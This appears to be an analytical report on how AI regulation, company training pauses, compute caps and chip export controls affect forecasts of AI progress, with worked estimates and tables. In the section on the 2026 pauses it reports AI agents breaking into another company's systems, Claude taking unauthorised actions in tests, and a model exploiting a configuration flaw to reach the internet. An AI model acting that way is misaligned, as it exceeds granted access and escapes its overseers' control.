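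In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe's economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. It relied on a European Commission study's figure that compliance added about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. Some of the researchers who wrote the study replied that this figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. Their objection is even stronger for frontier developers, most of whom were writing safety frameworks before any law required them.

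The GDPR offers better evidence for the critics, because researchers could observe what happened after it took effect. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the arrival of new apps fell by about half. Rules about data and disclosure can therefore change an industry. But the GDPR applied to small app makers with thin profits and restricted what they could do with people's data, while the American AI laws exempt anyone who trains models with fewer than 10^26 operations and place few limits on how a model is built.

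The AI record so far gives the critics little support. In October 2026, nine months after California's law took effect, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Progress might have been even faster without the law, but the estimate suggests that any effect of the law was small compared with other influences. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's bill, including its audits. They would probably have opposed it if they had expected it to delay their progress by months, although large companies may also welcome rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet.

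The EU is the hardest case to judge. Its fines are large enough to affect business decisions, and it can have a model withdrawn, a power the American laws don't include. A developer might release a model later in Europe, or not release it there at all. This would make a forecast of AI use by European companies less accurate long before it affected a forecast of what the best models can do.

### Which series need a new baseline

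The same law can therefore be modest for one forecast and a break for another.

| Series | Probable effect of the reporting and audit laws | How to forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Very small unless investors expect much stricter rules | Extend the trend |
| Time horizon of public models | Small; perhaps a single shift if releases come later | Extend the trend and watch release dates |
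| Number of models above 10^26 operations | Possible bunching below the line | Use the compute of each model instead |
| Published safety frameworks | More of them, perhaps with vaguer promises | Track what they promise as well as how many there are |
| Reported incidents | Large jump or a new definition | Start a new series |
| Audit findings | Almost none before 2028, then a sudden supply | Wait for several years of audits |

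Researchers who start a new incident series when a reporting law takes effect can keep counting voluntary disclosures by their old method for a year and compare the two counts. If the official total is 36 and the old method finds 10, they can multiply earlier counts by 3.6 for a rough estimate of how many incidents would have been reported under the law. This assumes that companies keep disclosing incidents voluntarily as they did before, which is doubtful once they can report confidentially to the state. Severe incidents provide a useful check, because journalists and victims tend to reveal them whether or not the law requires a report. If official reports triple while the number of deaths and large losses stays flat, most of the increase probably comes from more reporting rather than more incidents.

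## Training pauses, compute caps and export controls

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies stopped training some of their models because of safety failures. Each pause was short, covered a single company, and ended when that company chose. Later proposals go much further, up to an international halt with no fixed end. Past trends are less useful for prediction the longer a measure lasts, the more of the industry it covers and the harder it is to abandon.

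### The company pauses of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 18 August 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

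Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company then stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

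OpenAI's next pause was wider. In September, a research model exploited a mistake in its configuration and reached the internet to a limited extent, so the company halted training of its strongest models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

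These pauses were too short to change a capability trend much. Suppose the time horizon of OpenAI's models normally doubles every four months, and all progress stopped during both of its pauses. The pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 0.8 months, so the horizon would be 2^(−0.8 ÷ 4), or 87 percent, of its trend value. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only some training and researchers kept working. Even a 13 percent loss would be hard to detect in data as noisy as METR's.

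Judged by the five questions, the August pauses had little precedent, and investors could have taken them as the start of a long slowdown, but the pauses ended within weeks. Resumed training suggests to investors that the old regime continues, as the return to normal money growth did to the public in Leeper and Zha's case B. Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings at the time (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Those plans don't suggest that investors expected a long halt, although such valuations depend on many other things.

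If every company lost six weeks a year to repeated pauses, progress would continue for only 10.5 months out of 12, and a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about 4.6. After a few years, the measured trend would include these pauses, and people would expect pauses of this kind. A forecaster who then subtracted time for them would count them twice.

### A wait of 14 days

Anthropic took a different approach in late November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

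In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the later start would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although it looks like the bigger step. He thought this figure slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues in the meantime, so the model that eventually starts training is better. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

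Repeated waits add up to little because research continues during each one. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, they finish what would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose 2.3 days. Over six generations of models, the waits total 84 days but set research back by only 14 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the company's earlier plans to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new plan, he thought slowing only to 85 was a more accurate comparison.

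Anthropic's 14-day wait matters to a forecaster mainly because it is a rule, whereas the later start of pretraining is a single action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. Lifland estimated that a wait of that length would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. Investors who see the 14-day wait as a first step towards such a law have a reason to change their plans now, though a weaker one because Anthropic calls the wait an experiment.

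### What the larger proposals ask for

In 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign it. Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

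In July 2026, he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter with more than 1,100 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In its central passage, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the employees ask the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter does not request an immediate slowdown, and developing those tools takes no computing power away from training. But some signatories decide how much their companies spend on training, so the letter is some evidence about future spending.

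In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that if a slowdown gave companies "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and they used it for safety research, the risk would fall greatly. Readers can easily mistake the phrase for a plan to delay AI by that long. He added that pacing does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

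A policy can delay a milestone by a year either by slowing growth or by stopping it for a time. Suppose the milestone is six doublings of the time horizon away, which takes two years at four months per doubling. If the doubling time lengthens to six months, the milestone arrives after three years. It arrives on the same date if growth stops completely for one year and then resumes at the old rate. But at the end of the first year, the time horizon has quadrupled under the slower growth and is unchanged under the stop. A forecaster therefore needs to know the planned path as well as the length of the delay.

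OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to pass certain capability thresholds until they can monitor and understand their models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One threshold might use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The capability trend could look normal until it reaches the limit, as it could if a government intended to act at a time horizon of 40 hours.

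Lifland, Halstead and colleagues set out four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause, during which companies could use all their computing power only to run existing models;
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research, perhaps 70 and 25 percent, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else;
- a rule that only models trained at least nine months or so earlier may help with AI research;
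- a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors to enforce it.

Of these policies, the compute cap has been worked out in the most detail. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having companies disclose how they divide their computing power, having an auditor check the figures, and then limiting the share that goes to making models more capable. At the company in their example, this share is 64 percent. They estimate that capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year.

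Different evidence suggests a shorter delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading US companies should be 13 months ahead of Chinese ones because they have 16 times as much computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent removes about 2.1 doublings, or seven months of progress. Both estimates are rough, and they measure slightly different things because Larsen and Dean expect AI to do more and more of the research.

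A cap on the share of computing power that a company can use for research need not change the long-run growth rate of research computing power. If the cap is 15 percent and the company's total computing power keeps doubling at the old rate, the amount available for research doubles at that rate too. The cap causes a one-time drop, and growth after that depends on how many chips investors still want to buy. They might buy fewer because research can use only a small part of them, or more because companies would have extra computing power to sell to customers. A cap on the absolute amount of research computing power would stop its growth once companies reached the limit, even if investors stayed enthusiastic.

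Any cap also gives companies a motive to cheat. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that basic audits would not be reliable enough under that pressure, though they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If companies relabel research as customer service, a forecaster who relies on the disclosed figures will wrongly infer a slowdown.

Lifland wants to go further than a cap. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed. One agreement he suggests is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and tracks chips to check compliance. *The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, reports that Amodei ranks a speed limit on self-improving AI among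 the hardest things for rival governments to agree on, harder than a ban on narrow dangerous uses or shared tests before release.

| Measure | Duration | Coverage | Who could check it | Is the trend forecast usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | One company | Mostly the company | Yes |
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days per model, as an experiment | One company | The company and outside evaluators | Yes, perhaps with a few weeks added |
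| Waiting period set by law | 60–90 days per model, adjustable | US frontier companies | A government agency | For a while, with months added |
| Compute cap with audits | Open-ended | Companies that join, or all if a law requires it | Independent auditors | Only as a baseline for comparison |
| International halt | Possibly many years | The United States, China and others | Inspectors who track chips | No |

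An open-ended, verified compute cap is a change of regime because it has no precedent in the data, it lasts, and its supporters want companies and investors to plan around it. It would affect every data series that depends on training.

Expectations about AI policy are also unsettled. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, while the Democrats' victories in the 2026 midterm elections have revived the debate over new rules. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a pause would be a mistake because development would later resume in a worse position, but he expects the US to try some form of pacing before long. If investors expect the same, spending may start to change before any law passes.

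### A six-month pause, worked through

Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and a pause stops all progress for six. It costs 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 doublings, so at the end of the pause capability is at

2^(−1.5) = 35 percent of trend

This assumes that the pause stops all progress, including better algorithms. If half of progress comes from growing computing power, and the pause stops only that half, the loss is 0.75 doublings and capability is at 2^(−0.75), or 59 percent, of trend. The one-half share is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

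In both versions, growth then returns to its old rate, but the trend runs six months or three months late. A forecaster who knows the dates of the pause can correct for this delay without knowing anything about expectations.

Now suppose the pause makes investors expect more pauses, and they halve the growth of computing power from then on. Before the pause, capability doubled three times a year, with 1.5 doublings from computing power and 1.5 from everything else. Computing power now adds 0.75, which leaves 2.25 doublings a year, or one every 5.3 months. The Lucas critique applies here because the change in investors' expectations keeps the slope lower even after the pause ends.

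| Capability as a share of trend, counted from the start of the pause | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress stops for six months | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Only growth in computing power stops for six months | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| As above, but computing power then grows half as fast | 59% | 46% | 27% |

A year after the partial pause ends, the change in investors' plans has set back progress as much as the pause did. The time horizon grows by a factor of 4.8 in that year, compared with 8 at the old rate. The forecaster may not have noticed the slowdown, because measurement error for a single model can easily exceed that difference. Spending plans and chip orders would give an earlier sign of it.

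### What chip export controls show about the response

No government has imposed a general pause on AI training, so nobody has observed how companies would respond to one. US export controls are the best-documented comparison. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, and the government blocked those a year later. It restricted another chip for China, the H20, in April 2025 but allowed sales again within months, and in December President Trump said China could buy the more powerful H200.

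Chinese companies bought chips and chipmaking machines before export controls tightened. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800 chips, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. They were worried about stricter rules, which arrived two months later. Bloomberg reported that in December 2023, the last month before Dutch restrictions took full effect, China imported $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. That was almost 1,000 percent more than a year earlier.

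Such a rush can mislead a forecaster in both directions. Suppose a country's companies need 50,000 chips a quarter, but they expect a ban and buy 100,000 in each of the two quarters before it. Someone who extends the trend in purchases will think demand has doubled. When the ban begins, purchases fall to zero, but companies have enough spare chips for another half-year, so a forecast that has capability falling on the day of the ban will be too low.

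Companies would have less room to speed up their research ahead of a training pause. The company in Larsen and Dean's example already uses 64 percent of its computing power to improve its models and only 19 percent to serve customers. If it stopped serving customers and moved that 19 percent to research, the computing power for research would grow by about 30 percent. By the earlier rule of thumb, that is worth little more than a month of progress, and the company would lose its revenue. However, if the pause exempted training runs already under way, the company could hurry to start a long one.

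Stored chips matter more once a pause ends. If companies may not train models but can keep building data centres, their computing power stays on trend, and they can use all of it when the pause is over. Researchers will also have collected data and tested ideas on existing models. In the example where only growth in computing power stops, capability might then climb back from 59 percent towards the old trend line. A pause in building data centres would leave a more lasting gap. Catching up is limited in either case, because a large run still takes months and, if AI does much of the research, companies will have worked during the pause without the better models they would otherwise have trained.

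Export controls on chips also encourage companies to use chips in other countries. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad and obtain some chips through smuggling. A company facing a pause at home could try to train its models in another country, unless the pause covered the company's training everywhere.

If only US companies paused training, Chinese companies could continue. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, so they would not overtake it during a six-month US pause even at their usual pace. Their progress would probably slow, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from US models. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind. A forecast of the world's best model can therefore treat a six-month US pause much like a worldwide one, but after a two-year US pause the best model would probably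 be Chinese.

Scarcity may also push companies to use chips more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of computing on H800 chips. Meta had reported 30.8 million hours on H100s for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which achieved similar results on many tests. DeepSeek used an eleventh of the computing time, and at first sight the export controls seem to be the reason.

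The comparison exaggerates the effect. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments. Meta had also chosen a simple design that uses the whole model for every word, while DeepSeek's uses only a small part. US companies were becoming more efficient too. In early 2025, Amodei argued that V3 was roughly in line with the normal decline in costs, though he supports the controls and runs a competing company. DeepSeek's parent had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, so DeepSeek did not depend entirely on efficiency.

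In its article, ChinaTalk doubts that scarcity makes companies more inventive overall, because those with more chips can run more experiments. A pause could therefore either speed up or slow down researchers' other improvements. In the six-month pause that stops only growth in computing power, capability ends up at 68 percent of trend if researchers improve everything else 25 percent faster than usual, and at 52 percent if the lack of experiments slows them by 25 percent. The export-control record does not show which is more likely.

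The controls also resemble Sims's political pendulum more than a single rule change. Officials tightened them, relented and then allowed better chips than before. Companies will therefore expect further changes, and the data since 2022 reflect their precautions. More tightening has influential supporters, including Amodei, who backs limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By now, companies would expect another round of this kind, even if its date surprised them. They would have no such experience to draw on for a first domestic cap on training.

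### Pledges as rules

A company can also announce in advance when it would pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised a pause if the company's models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that a new version had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later, Anthropic voluntarily paused part of its training.

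Nobody seems to have measured how the change affected investors' expectations. Suppose investors had seen a 30 percent chance that the old policy would stop Anthropic for six months, and the new version lowered this to 10 percent. The expected delay would fall from 1.8 months to 0.6, which is a small change for an industry forecast, particularly since it applies to one company. The policy change could matter more as a sign of how companies treat their promises. Anyone who saw Anthropic drop a promise when competition increased has reason to trust the next one less, whether it comes from Anthropic or a rival.

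OpenAI's promises are conditional too. Its 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). If two companies each promise to hold back for as long as the other does, they can keep their promises by both holding back or by both racing. A forecaster can't tell from the promises alone which will happen, much as a central bank's rule can be consistent with several paths for inflation.

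The outcome then depends on what each company believes about the other, so it matters whether outsiders can check those beliefs. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither has fully done so, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, since Amodei does not explain how the company would find out.

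So far, the companies' actions have been a better guide than their promises. In 2026 they paused for days or weeks after serious incidents and resumed once they had fixed the fault. Three pauses are very little data for estimating a rule, and a worse incident could lead to a much longer pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". His concern is safety, but a predictable rule would also help forecasters, as Lucas argued.
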